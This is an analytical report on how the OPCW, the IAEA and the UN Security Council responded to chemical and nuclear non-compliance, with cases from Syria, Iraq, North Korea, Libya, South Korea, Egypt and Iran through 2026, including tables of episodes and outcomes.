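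Inspectors made the largest discovery in May 2026, after security threats had kept them out of the country for several weeks. They found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs at undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria, along with ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's OPCW ambassador said the authorities had detained 18 suspects, including major generals.

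On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, an ingredient of nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, which are far easier to destroy than filled ones. They were the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. In late November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

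### Why Syria got its vote back early

Under the 2021 terms, Syria should have waited longer, because the Director-General reported in May 2026 that it had still not completed any of the three measures. Of the 26 problems with its declaration, 19 were unresolved in both March and September 2026. These involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

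The members changed the condition for restoring Syria's suspended rights. In October 2025 the Executive Council encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. The next month the Conference let the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. The same day it approved plans for verifying the storage and destruction of the weapons Syria had just declared.

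The case for leniency was strong. The condition suited a government that knew what it was hiding, but the new government had incomplete records and few experts, and was still searching for the weapons itself. Keeping the penalty until the last problem was solved would have punished Assad's successors for his secrecy. It might also have made them less willing to report embarrassing discoveries. Restoring Syria's rights conceded little, because the country remained bound by all its obligations and inspections continued.

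The 2025 decision makes future conditions less credible, because a state facing suspension can now point out that members settled for partial progress in the only case so far. Syria's change of government would be hard for another violator to imitate, which limits the damage. Members also tried to limit it by writing into the decision that it set no precedent, but governments will still remember the case.

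Politics outside the OPCW also favoured restoring Syria's voting rights. The vote came a day after American officials announced that Washington would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Newsday, 2026). Western and Arab governments wanted to rehabilitate the new Syria, and restoring its rights was one of the easier concessions they could offer.

### Whether the suspension made a difference

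L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic but adds that it sent Syria a political signal that the OPCW would not accept breaches. The record under Assad supports the view that it was largely symbolic. His government had withstood civil war, foreign air strikes and severe economic sanctions, so it had little reason to confess to mass killing to regain one vote among 193.

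The suspension did not end the attacks either. The latest one that investigators have attributed to Assad's forces was at Douma in April 2018, three years before the vote. American, British and French missile strikes followed within a week, and Assad's army soon recaptured most of the rebel enclaves it had been gassing. The strikes and the recapture are each a better explanation for the decline than the suspension.

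A more favourable reading is that the suspension shaped what happened after Assad. It kept the breach on the agenda while several governments were restoring relations with him. His successors inherited a written list of what Syria had to declare and a clear incentive to declare it, since doing so could get the suspension lifted. The new government evidently wanted this, because Qatar, which was passing its messages to the OPCW, campaigned for it.

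This argument has some merit, but most of the useful record came from the staff who tested Syria's declaration and investigated the attacks. Their list of problems and suspected sites would have existed even if Syria had kept its vote. The new government also had stronger reasons to cooperate. Abdulghany names relief from sanctions, money for reconstruction and international acceptance. The government also had a security motive, because armed groups might find the weapons first. It had already been opening sites to inspectors for months when the members offered to relax the condition for restoring its rights.

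The suspension therefore did not compel Assad to do anything, and it gave his successors at most a small extra incentive to comply. The evidence that inspectors patiently collected despite his government's obstruction mattered more, although it produced results only because a war removed that government.

### Two episodes

The disarmament of 2013 fits the scheme awkwardly, because Syria had not then joined any treaty that banned possessing chemical weapons. Its use of them did violate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, to which it was a party, and the Security Council formally raised the matter in Resolution 2118. The best label is "complied after outside pressure (temporary)". This is generous because Syria hid weapons from the start, but it did surrender 1,300 tonnes before returning to chemical attacks.

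Syria's surrender of its declared stockpile counts as compelled, though by a threat of force from outside the OPCW. Assad told Russian television at the time that he was acting on Moscow's proposal and that American threats had not influenced him. But Russia made its proposal only once air strikes looked likely, and Syria had refused to join the treaty for sixteen years before that.

The second episode covers the hidden weapons and the later attacks. It dates from November 2016, when the Executive Council responded to the joint investigation by putting Syria's programme on the agenda of all its regular sessions. The episode remains open because Syria has yet to declare and destroy all of its chemical weapons programme. If Syria does so, the label will be "complied after a change of government", because cooperation began with the new rulers, even though foreign donors have pledged more than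 €64 million for the OPCW's work there. Syria's nuclear breach is a separate episode at the IAEA.

| Episode | OPCW response | Outcome | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, chemical disarmament, raised 2013 | Destruction timetable, backed by Resolution 2118 | Complied after outside pressure (temporary) | Yes, for the declared stockpile |
| Syria, hidden weapons and later attacks, raised 2016 | Attribution, 90-day demand, suspension of rights, recommended trade limits | Still open | No |

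## IAEA findings of non-compliance in Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Syria

The IAEA's Board of Governors has found six states in non-compliance with their nuclear safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran, which it has found non-compliant twice. Four of the first five returned to compliance after a war, a deal or the fall of a government, while North Korea built nuclear weapons.

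### Safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids all its members except five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. Each of the others must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Inspectors check the accounts, measure and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that the agreement covers all nuclear material, declared or not. So a government that hides some is in breach even if it never builds a weapon.

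For decades, IAEA inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, discovered in 1991, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report related work, such as making certain equipment, and must let inspectors into more places. Once inspectors have settled every question, the IAEA can conclude that the state has no undeclared nuclear material, which is a much stronger finding than confirming the declared stock. No state has to accept the protocol, and Syria had still not brought it into force in September 2026, when Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, urged it to do so on Britain's behalf.

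### How a case reaches the Board

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute uses "shall" for each step that takes a case from the inspectors to the Director General, the Board and then the Security Council. In *Proliferation Alert!*, Findlay (2015) reviewed every case up to that year and found that none had moved through these steps automatically. Inspectors usually raise a discrepancy with the plant's operator first, then with the head of safeguards in Vienna. The Director General often tries to settle the matter with the government before telling the Board. This is a sensible way to treat honest mistakes, but it also keeps quietly corrected breaches off the record.

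The Board has more freedom than the Statute suggests, because the safeguards agreements say that it "may" report a state, not that it must. They also let it act without proof that anyone is building a bomb, when the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. According to Carlson, the drafters chose this wording because inspectors were unlikely ever to find a weapon. He puts the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities. Before acting, the Board must give the state every reasonable chance to explain itself.

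Member states have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. Carlson interprets it as a material breach, meaning one that concerns the purpose of the agreement. In 2003 the IAEA's lawyers advised that the Director General could decide whether to report a breach and whether to call it non-compliance. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) recounts that the staff have since written of "breaches" and "failures" and left the Board to decide whether these amount to non-compliance.

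### The IAEA's own penalties

The IAEA can impose three penalties itself: ending assistance, recalling material and equipment, and suspending membership rights. In these five cases, the Board imposed only the first, and only once, when it stopped all non-medical technical aid to North Korea in June 1994.

The Board hinted at suspending Iraq in 1991 by citing the relevant article in its resolution, but went no further. It did not recall material in any of the five cases. Inspectors removed nuclear material from Iraq, but on the Security Council's orders, and Libya's equipment left the country under a deal with the United States and Britain.

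Findlay attributes the Board's restraint to fear that a punished state will quit the IAEA and perhaps the NPT too. North Korea left the agency three days after losing its aid. Suspension is a particularly weak threat against such a government because it removes rights the government is ready to give up.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq tried to build a nuclear bomb at undeclared sites while the IAEA was inspecting its declared ones. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it in Resolution 687 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and gave inspectors far wider powers than a safeguards agreement does. The Council relied on intelligence from its members and did not wait for the IAEA to establish a breach.

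Even then, the first inspection, in May, found little. The inspector David Kay recalled that the team's report would have said Iraq had nothing if three experts from a separate UN commission had not pressed for caveats. The second inspection uncovered extensive undeclared work on weapons.

In July the Board made the IAEA's first finding of non-compliance, against Iraq, by 31 votes to one with three abstentions. Iraq held a seat on the Board at the time and cast the vote against.

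Over the next six years inspectors dismantled the programme. By October 1997 the IAEA saw no significant difference between its own understanding of Iraq's past work and Iraq's latest declaration, and Director General Hans Blix suggested informally that the Security Council could treat nuclear disarmament as complete. The United States resisted because it feared that closing the nuclear file would strengthen the case for lifting sanctions while questions about Iraq's other weapons remained open. Those questions were genuine, but the US resistance meant that Iraq gained nothing from its nuclear compliance, and in 1998 it stopped cooperating.

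After the American-led invasion of 2003, a long search found no revived weapons programme. The IAEA did not formally vouch for Iraq's cooperation until March 2010, and the Security Council lifted the last weapons sanctions that December. One reason for the delay was that nobody had set a procedure for closing a case.

Iraq's compliance counts as compelled, because it hid its nuclear programme until military defeat and the Security Council's orders forced disclosure. The IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance added little, since the Security Council had acted three months earlier.

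### Romania, 1992

Romania's breach involved only about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Scientists at a research institute in Pitești separated it in 1985, under the Communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and did not report it. The government that followed his found out in April 1992 while reorganising the institute and asked the IAEA for a special inspection. Inspectors confirmed the unreported separation in May.

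In June the Board's chair spoke of non-compliance "by the former regime" and thanked Romania's new government. The chair had Director General Hans Blix inform the Security Council "for information purposes", which signalled that the Board wanted no action. Mohamed ElBaradei, then an adviser to Blix and later his successor, wrote that Romania's new leaders had wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further. Ceaușescu was already dead, and they had nothing to lose from a finding against him.

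### North Korea, 1992 to 2009

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but took more than six years. In May 1992 it declared its nuclear holdings, and inspectors arrived within weeks and took samples of the plutonium it had listed.

Plutonium changes in composition at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when it was made. The samples did not match North Korea's account and indicated at least one earlier, undeclared round of reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The measured difference was only 60 grams, below the 100 grams that the IAEA normally treats as a discrepancy, and the staff debated whether to tell Blix. The inspector Olli Heinonen argued that they should, because he suspected that North Korea was hiding more.

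The IAEA focused on two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, that seemed to store reprocessing waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated. Blix first had his chief inspector ask officials on the spot to declare the sites. In December he requested "visits", hoping the milder word would make access easier to grant. When that failed, he asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused.

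At a closed meeting on 22 February 1993, the Board looked at American satellite images, the first intelligence a member state had shared with it. The images showed a trench running from the reprocessing building to an underground tank. North Korea's ambassador called them fakes. Brazil, China, India and Russia had been reluctant to order a special inspection, but a few days later the Board agreed unanimously that access to both sites was "essential and urgent".

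North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the NPT, a step it suspended in June. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, by 28 votes to two (China and Libya) with four abstentions. China also opposed any demand in the Security Council that North Korea comply. The resolution adopted in May, which imposed no sanctions, therefore only "called upon" North Korea to do so.

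In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that made the reactor's history much harder to reconstruct. The IAEA Board cut off aid on 10 June, and North Korea left the agency on 13 June. The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement was still binding.

The United States then negotiated an agreement that the Board and the Security Council had failed to secure. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze five facilities at Yongbyon and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return it was to get fuel oil, two modern power reactors and normal relations with Washington. North Korea would receive key reactor parts only once the IAEA could certify full compliance, which put off the question of the missing plutonium for years. ElBaradei complained that this left North Korea in an "automatic state of noncompliance". He was right, but the freeze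 held for eight years, which was more than any formal decision by the Board or the Security Council had achieved.

The IAEA held technical talks with North Korea until November 2001 without settling the original questions. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003. The Board reported the country to the Security Council again in February, and the Council again could not agree on a response.

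The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Another agreement brought inspectors back to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor a shutdown, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and carried out a second test the next month. It had conducted four more tests by the end of 2017.

The outcome is "did not comply". The freeze does not count as a temporary return to compliance, because North Korea never opened the two waste sites or accounted for its plutonium. The IAEA performed well, as its inspectors caught a false declaration within months and the Board issued its finding in under a year. The failure came at the Security Council. Earlier sanctions might have made a difference, but this is far from certain, because the much heavier ones imposed since 2006 have not made North Korea disarm.

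### Why special inspections are so rare

The IAEA used special inspections a few times before 1991. According to Findlay, its legal adviser Laura Rockwood recalled hearing of three, all at declared sites. Since then the agency has formally sought only two, one in Romania at the government's request and one in North Korea, which refused. It has never carried one out at an undeclared site against a government's wishes.

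One explanation for the IAEA's reluctance to request special inspections is that a request turns a technical disagreement into a public confrontation, and inspectors still cannot enter without the government's consent. Staff therefore prefer less confrontational forms of access, such as voluntary visits or, where a state has accepted it, the Additional Protocol. North Korea's reaction in 1993 probably matters as well, since it is the only government to have faced an unwelcome request and it announced its withdrawal from the NPT within weeks.

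At the OPCW, a challenge inspection requires one member state to accuse another, and no state has been willing to do so. IAEA special inspections are almost as rare, even though the Director General can request them without any single government having to make an accusation, so states' reluctance to accuse one another cannot fully explain why such inspections are rare.

Syria gave the IAEA a chance to revive special inspections. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) argued that the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open its suspected sites and then sought a special inspection. Goldschmidt had run the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, and his successor, Heinonen, made the same case in 2010. The agency never sought one. Syria would very likely have refused, but refusing would itself have been a clear breach and could have led the Board to find Syria non-compliant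 sooner.

### Libya, 2004

On 19 December 2003 the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British specialists had been visiting Libyan sites for months without telling the IAEA. Libya had worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on how to build a nuclear weapon. Its suppliers belonged to a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan.

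Washington and London planned to ship the sensitive equipment to the United States themselves. Libya wanted the IAEA involved, and ElBaradei threatened to tell the Board that the two governments were stopping him from doing his job. They agreed that inspectors would measure, sample and seal everything before it was shipped.

In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance and praised it in the same resolution. As with Romania, the Board informed the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya had sought this reassurance because, after the invasion of Iraq, it feared that a referral would become a pretext for attack. The United States rewarded Libya by lifting some sanctions in April 2004 and taking it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. The IAEA closed the file in 2008.

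Libya belongs under "complied after outside pressure", since it struck a bargain with two governments before it confessed. It is less clear whether the pressure compelled Gaddafi. Sanctions had hurt Libya for years and the invasion of Iraq gave him reason to worry, but he may have decided for himself that an unfinished weapons programme was worth less than trade and diplomatic recognition. The evidence supports both accounts, so this case does not count as compelled. The Board's finding came three months after his decision and so cannot have caused it.

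### Syria, 2011 to 2026

In September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a building near Deir al-Zor in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found that the Syrians had razed the ruins and put up a new building. Samples from the site still contained particles of processed uranium. The Syrian government said the destroyed building had been a missile facility, produced no documents to support this and refused further visits.

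In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The finding against Iraq had received 31 votes. Findlay sees the decline in support as a sign of growing political division on the Board, mainly between Western and non-aligned states, but adds that the evidence had also become more technical and ambiguous. The second explanation fits Syria well, since the main evidence had been bombed and then bulldozed.

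Little happened for the next thirteen years. In 2024, the Assad government let inspectors take samples at three related locations in Syria, and they found additional processed uranium at one of them, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Assad fell that December, and in June 2025 his successor, al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access.

Syria told the IAEA in a letter of 17 July 2026 that it had discovered a store of nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors excavated the bombed site and visited the store. They confirmed that Assad's government should have declared a reactor, a plant that made its fuel and a storage site for the fuel. They also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Director General Rafael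 Grossi said that a reactor of this type could quickly have produced material for weapons.

Syria filed the missing reports and placed the uranium under IAEA seals and surveillance. On 9 September the Board ended the finding by consensus, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The IAEA was still waiting for laboratory results, and Britain asked it to establish where the material had come from.

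Denmark, speaking for the Nordic and Baltic states, told the Board that it had been "necessary and productive" to keep the case open, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IAEA Board of Governors* (2026). This is partly right, because the new government inherited a specific accusation that it could clear up, and a formal decision rewarded it for doing so. But in thirteen years the finding had led Assad only to grant limited access in 2024, and his successors had wider reasons to cooperate. This report therefore labels the case "complied after a change of government". Israel's air strike stopped the reactor but did not bring Syria into compliance, because tonnes of undeclared fuel stayed hidden for almost nineteen years.

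### South Korea and Egypt: breaches without a finding

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned of older experiments, including the separation of a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known about or authorised this work. ElBaradei reported the failures to the Board as "a matter of serious concern". The Board's chair repeated the phrase, noted that the quantities were small and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board adopted no resolution and did not report the case to the Security Council.

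Egypt's case came up weeks later, after IAEA staff noticed scientific papers describing undeclared work. Egypt had failed to report 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, some imported fuel rods and experiments that ran from 1990 to 2003. ElBaradei called this "a matter of concern", and the Board again made no finding of non-compliance.

Both countries were friends of the United States, which raises the suspicion that the Board is more lenient with US allies. The evidence is stronger in South Korea's case. Findlay recounts that some State Department officials did not want a key ally treated like Iran, that South Korea reportedly lobbied hard in Washington, and that the American ambassador told the Board the violation was not worth reporting. The violation also seems unlikely to have been an innocent oversight, because South Korea denied the plutonium work in 1999 and refused inspectors' requests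 to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003.

Goldschmidt also blames politics, but not friendship with Washington as such. He argues that reporting South Korea would have been embarrassing while it was in talks on the North's nuclear programme, and before the Board had made any finding against Iran for much worse breaches. In Egypt's case, he thinks the Board probably followed the South Korean precedent and did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

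The counterargument is that the Board was judging how serious each case was. The amounts were small, South Korea and Egypt both corrected their declarations, and ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, attributed Egypt's failures to neglect. Goldschmidt agrees that neither case showed signs of military involvement or a policy of systematic concealment. Not all American officials tried to protect South Korea, either. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, suggested reporting it, though some suspected that he wanted to make it easier to refer Iran.

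South Korea's and Egypt's breaches were minor, which is a good reason for not punishing them but a weaker one for not finding them non-compliant. Romania had separated a comparably tiny amount of plutonium and reported it voluntarily, yet the Board still found non-compliance. Libya's case, months before the South Korean and Egyptian decisions, had shown that a finding could come with praise and no sanctions. The most obvious difference is that Romania's finding concerned a government that no longer existed, while findings against South Korea and Egypt would have embarrassed governments in office. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern of favouring allies, but they suggest that the Board considered whom a finding would offend as well as the facts of each case.

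### How the breaches came to light

The IAEA's own work uncovered two of these seven breaches. Its sampling showed that North Korea's declaration was false, which American satellite images later supported, and its review of scientific papers led it to Egypt's breach. The Gulf War led to the discovery of Iraq's breach, and an air strike and foreign intelligence revealed Syria's reactor. Romania, Libya and South Korea disclosed their own breaches, although South Korea did so while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, when inspectors already had suspicions. None of the cases began with a defector, but Iraq handed over many more documents after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995.

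The governments with the best intelligence did not always share it in time to be useful. The United States had concluded by 2007 that Syria was building a reactor, but did not inform the IAEA until seven months after Israel had destroyed the reactor. ElBaradei complained that the delay made the agency "look like fools". It also kept inspectors from demanding access while the building still stood.

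### Outcomes

South Korea and Egypt count as episodes because the Director General formally reported their breaches to the Board. Neither received aid, faced sanctions or changed government before correcting its declarations. That leaves only the category of compliance under the body's own pressure, as with the United States at the OPCW, though no evidence links either correction to a threatened penalty.

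| Episode | How it came to light | IAEA response | Outcome | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, raised 1991 | War, then inspections | Finding, referral, hint of suspension | Complied after outside pressure (1997) | Yes, by war and the Security Council |
| Romania, raised 1992 | Confession by a new government | Finding, report for information | Complied after a change of government (1992) | No |
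| North Korea, raised 1993 | IAEA sampling | Demand for special inspection, finding, referral, aid cut | Did not comply | No |
| Libya, raised 2003 | Confession after secret talks | Finding, report for information | Complied after outside pressure (2008) | Not counted, motive disputed |
| South Korea, raised 2004 | Confession under the Additional Protocol | Statement of concern | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2007) | No |
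| Egypt, raised 2005 | IAEA reading of published papers | Statement of concern | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2008) | No |
| Syria, nuclear, raised 2008 | Air strike and intelligence | Finding, referral | Complied after a change of government (2026) | No |

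## Iran and the IAEA, 2002 to 2026

Iran's case is the longest test of referral to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 and again in 2026. In between, other governments tried sanctions, a negotiated deal and air strikes. The deal achieved the most, because Iran kept to strict limits that inspectors could verify for three and a half years. By November 2026 inspectors were visiting only one power station, and the IAEA could not account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

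### Secret sites and the first referral

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz plant was for enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5% and weapons need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can make both. At Arak, Iran planned a reactor whose used fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons.

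Several states had briefed the IAEA on possible undeclared work since the early 1990s, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt's *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (2012). The United States reportedly did so nearly three months before the press conference. But inspectors could not confirm these claims without access.

IAEA inspectors reached the sites in February 2003. That November, Director General ElBaradei reported that Iran had imported uranium without declaring it, used some of it to test centrifuges, enriched uranium with lasers, separated plutonium and concealed its activities. These breaches were far more serious than Romania's, yet the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Gerami and Goldschmidt link the delay to the American-led invasion of Iraq, which had divided the Board's members, and note that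 the Board traditionally decided by consensus.

The delay also gave Britain, France and Germany something to offer Iran. In October 2003 Iran agreed with them to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and cooperate fully with inspectors, and the Board chose not to report it to the Security Council. Iran kept up some enrichment-related work, so the four governments negotiated a more detailed suspension in November 2004. That suspension ended in August 2005, when Iran, under its new president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, resumed converting uranium into the forms needed for enrichment.

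On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one (Venezuela), with 12 abstentions that included Russia and China. It delayed referring Iran to the Security Council to give it more time. In January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research at Natanz. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February by 27 votes to three (Cuba, Syria and Venezuela), with five abstentions. Russia and China voted in favour. Two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol.

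By then ElBaradei had reported that Iran had taken steps to correct the breaches he described in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that Iran had no legal obligation to do what the Board was now asking, such as suspending enrichment and ratifying the Additional Protocol. The main practical effect of the referral was that the Security Council could create that obligation.

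### UN sanctions and Iran's growing programme

The Security Council began in March 2006 with a non-binding statement and then adopted six resolutions.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | Made the suspension of enrichment mandatory |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | Imposed the first sanctions, on nuclear and missile trade |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Banned Iranian arms exports and froze more assets |
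| 1803, March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | Added travel bans and cargo inspections |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15, 0, 0 | Repeated the earlier demands |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Banned major arms sales to Iran and work on nuclear-capable missiles |

Russia and China voted for all six Security Council resolutions but insisted on milder sanctions than Western governments wanted. The resolutions are the Council's firmest response to any IAEA referral that did not involve a war or a nuclear test.

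Iran kept enriching uranium. In spring 2006 it had one working group of 164 centrifuges. By late 2007 it was running about 3,000 centrifuges, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000, of which roughly half were operating. In February 2010 it began enriching to 20%, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

Iran also gave the IAEA less warning of new plants. In March 2007 it announced it would no longer follow modified Code 3.1, a rule requiring a state to hand over a facility's design as soon as it decides to build. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, built inside a mountain near Qom. The Board said Iran's silence about Fordow was inconsistent with its obligations but made no new finding of non-compliance.

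The most damaging sanctions came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. The UN resolutions had made it easier for other governments to justify these sanctions, but the resolutions alone might not have brought Iran to serious negotiations.

### The 2015 deal

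Iran agreed to an interim freeze in November 2013. In July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and wider inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return.

Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, only to 3.67%, and with no more than 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. It had to disable the core of the Arak reactor, and it could not produce uranium metal, a material used in bombs, for fifteen years. It resumed applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The IAEA also gained monitoring rights that neither agreement provides, including cameras in centrifuge workshops and devices that measured enrichment continuously.

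Iran had to answer questions about its past nuclear work before the sanctions ended. In December 2015 Director General Yukiya Amano concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had organised work relevant to building a nuclear explosive. The Board closed its consideration of the matter that month. On 16 January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps, the Security Council's earlier requirements lapsed and Western governments lifted their own nuclear sanctions.

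The Security Council had ordered Iran six times to stop enriching uranium. The deal let Iran continue on a small scale, so it never obeyed the original order. Critics also objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles. The deal's defenders could reply that the number of centrifuges kept rising during years of sanctions and fell under the deal. There is strong evidence that Iran kept to the deal itself until July 2019. Up to then, the IAEA, the UN, the European Union and the remaining governments in the deal all reported that Iran was meeting its commitments, apart from two small excesses of heavy water, a reactor material, which it soon corrected.

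### How snapback worked

The negotiators had to plan for Iranian cheating. Restoring sanctions in the ordinary way would have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. They therefore reversed the question put to the vote, in a procedure known as snapback, which the Security Council wrote into Resolution 2231:

1. A country taking part in the deal notified the Security Council that Iran was failing significantly to perform its commitments.
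2. The notice started a 30-day clock. In that time the Security Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one, the Council's president had to.
3. The usual voting rules applied, so any permanent member could veto the resolution.
4. If the Security Council had not adopted it when the 30 days ran out, the old sanctions resolutions applied again.

The United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions with a single veto, even if Russia voted to continue relief, whereas a veto normally protects the accused government. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025.

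President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. In August 2020 his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, tried to use snapback anyway, because it was the only sanctions procedure that Russia and China could not block. The Security Council's president replied that the United States had lost the right to use it by leaving the deal, and most members agreed.

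### The deal breaks down

Iran stayed within the deal's limits for fourteen months after the United States withdrew, then began to exceed them in July 2019. It cited a clause that let it stop meeting its commitments if the other parties restored sanctions. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1. It also ended the deal's extra monitoring, although cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement. After the Board criticised Iran in June 2022, the IAEA had to remove all the monitoring equipment it had installed under the deal. Iran enriched uranium to 60%, and by mid-2025 its stock of enriched uranium was more than twenty times what the deal allowed.

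High enrichment does not breach a safeguards agreement if the state declares it. The Board's second finding concerned older activity. From 2019, inspectors reported processed uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. In 2023 Iran explained the particles at one of them to the IAEA's satisfaction. It suggested that sabotage might account for the other traces and complained that the investigation relied on false documents from Israel. Grossi told the Board that Iran had either not answered questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to clean up the locations. Iran also corrected a discrepancy in its uranium accounts in February 2024 but withdrew the correction that October.

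On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully with this investigation. The vote was 19 to three, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed and 11 members abstaining, far less support than the 2006 referral received. The Board again postponed reporting the case to the Security Council, and the United States and its European allies called the delay Iran's "final opportunity". The same day Iran announced a new enrichment plant in a secure location.

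Inspectors had planned to visit the new plant, at Isfahan, on 13 June, but cancelled when Israel attacked Iran that day. The United States joined the attack on 21 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. On 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

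### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired. They had offered to delay it if Iran reopened talks with Washington, let inspectors back in and accounted for its uranium. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume and how Iran would report on the bombed sites, but the three countries judged it insufficient.

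The resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deadline to April 2026, and their resolution failed by the same margin. Each needed nine votes to pass, so the Western powers did not have to use their vetoes. The earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force on 27 September.

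Russia, China and Iran say they did not. In a joint letter of 18 October they argued that the three European governments had stopped keeping their side of the deal and so had no right to accuse Iran. They also argued that the Europeans had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure, and that the Security Council's role had ended that day as originally scheduled.

The complaint about procedure has some basis. The Europeans formally opened a dispute in January 2020, but the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government then took action under the dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that they tried in good faith to resolve the matter both within the procedure and outside it. The complaint about standing is weaker, because the Europeans never left the deal as the United States had, although in 2023 they kept some sanctions they were due to lift. The argument about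 the expiry date works only if the earlier notice was invalid. The Security Council's conduct also favours the Europeans, since its president refused to act on Pompeo's notice in 2020 but put a resolution to the vote in 2025.

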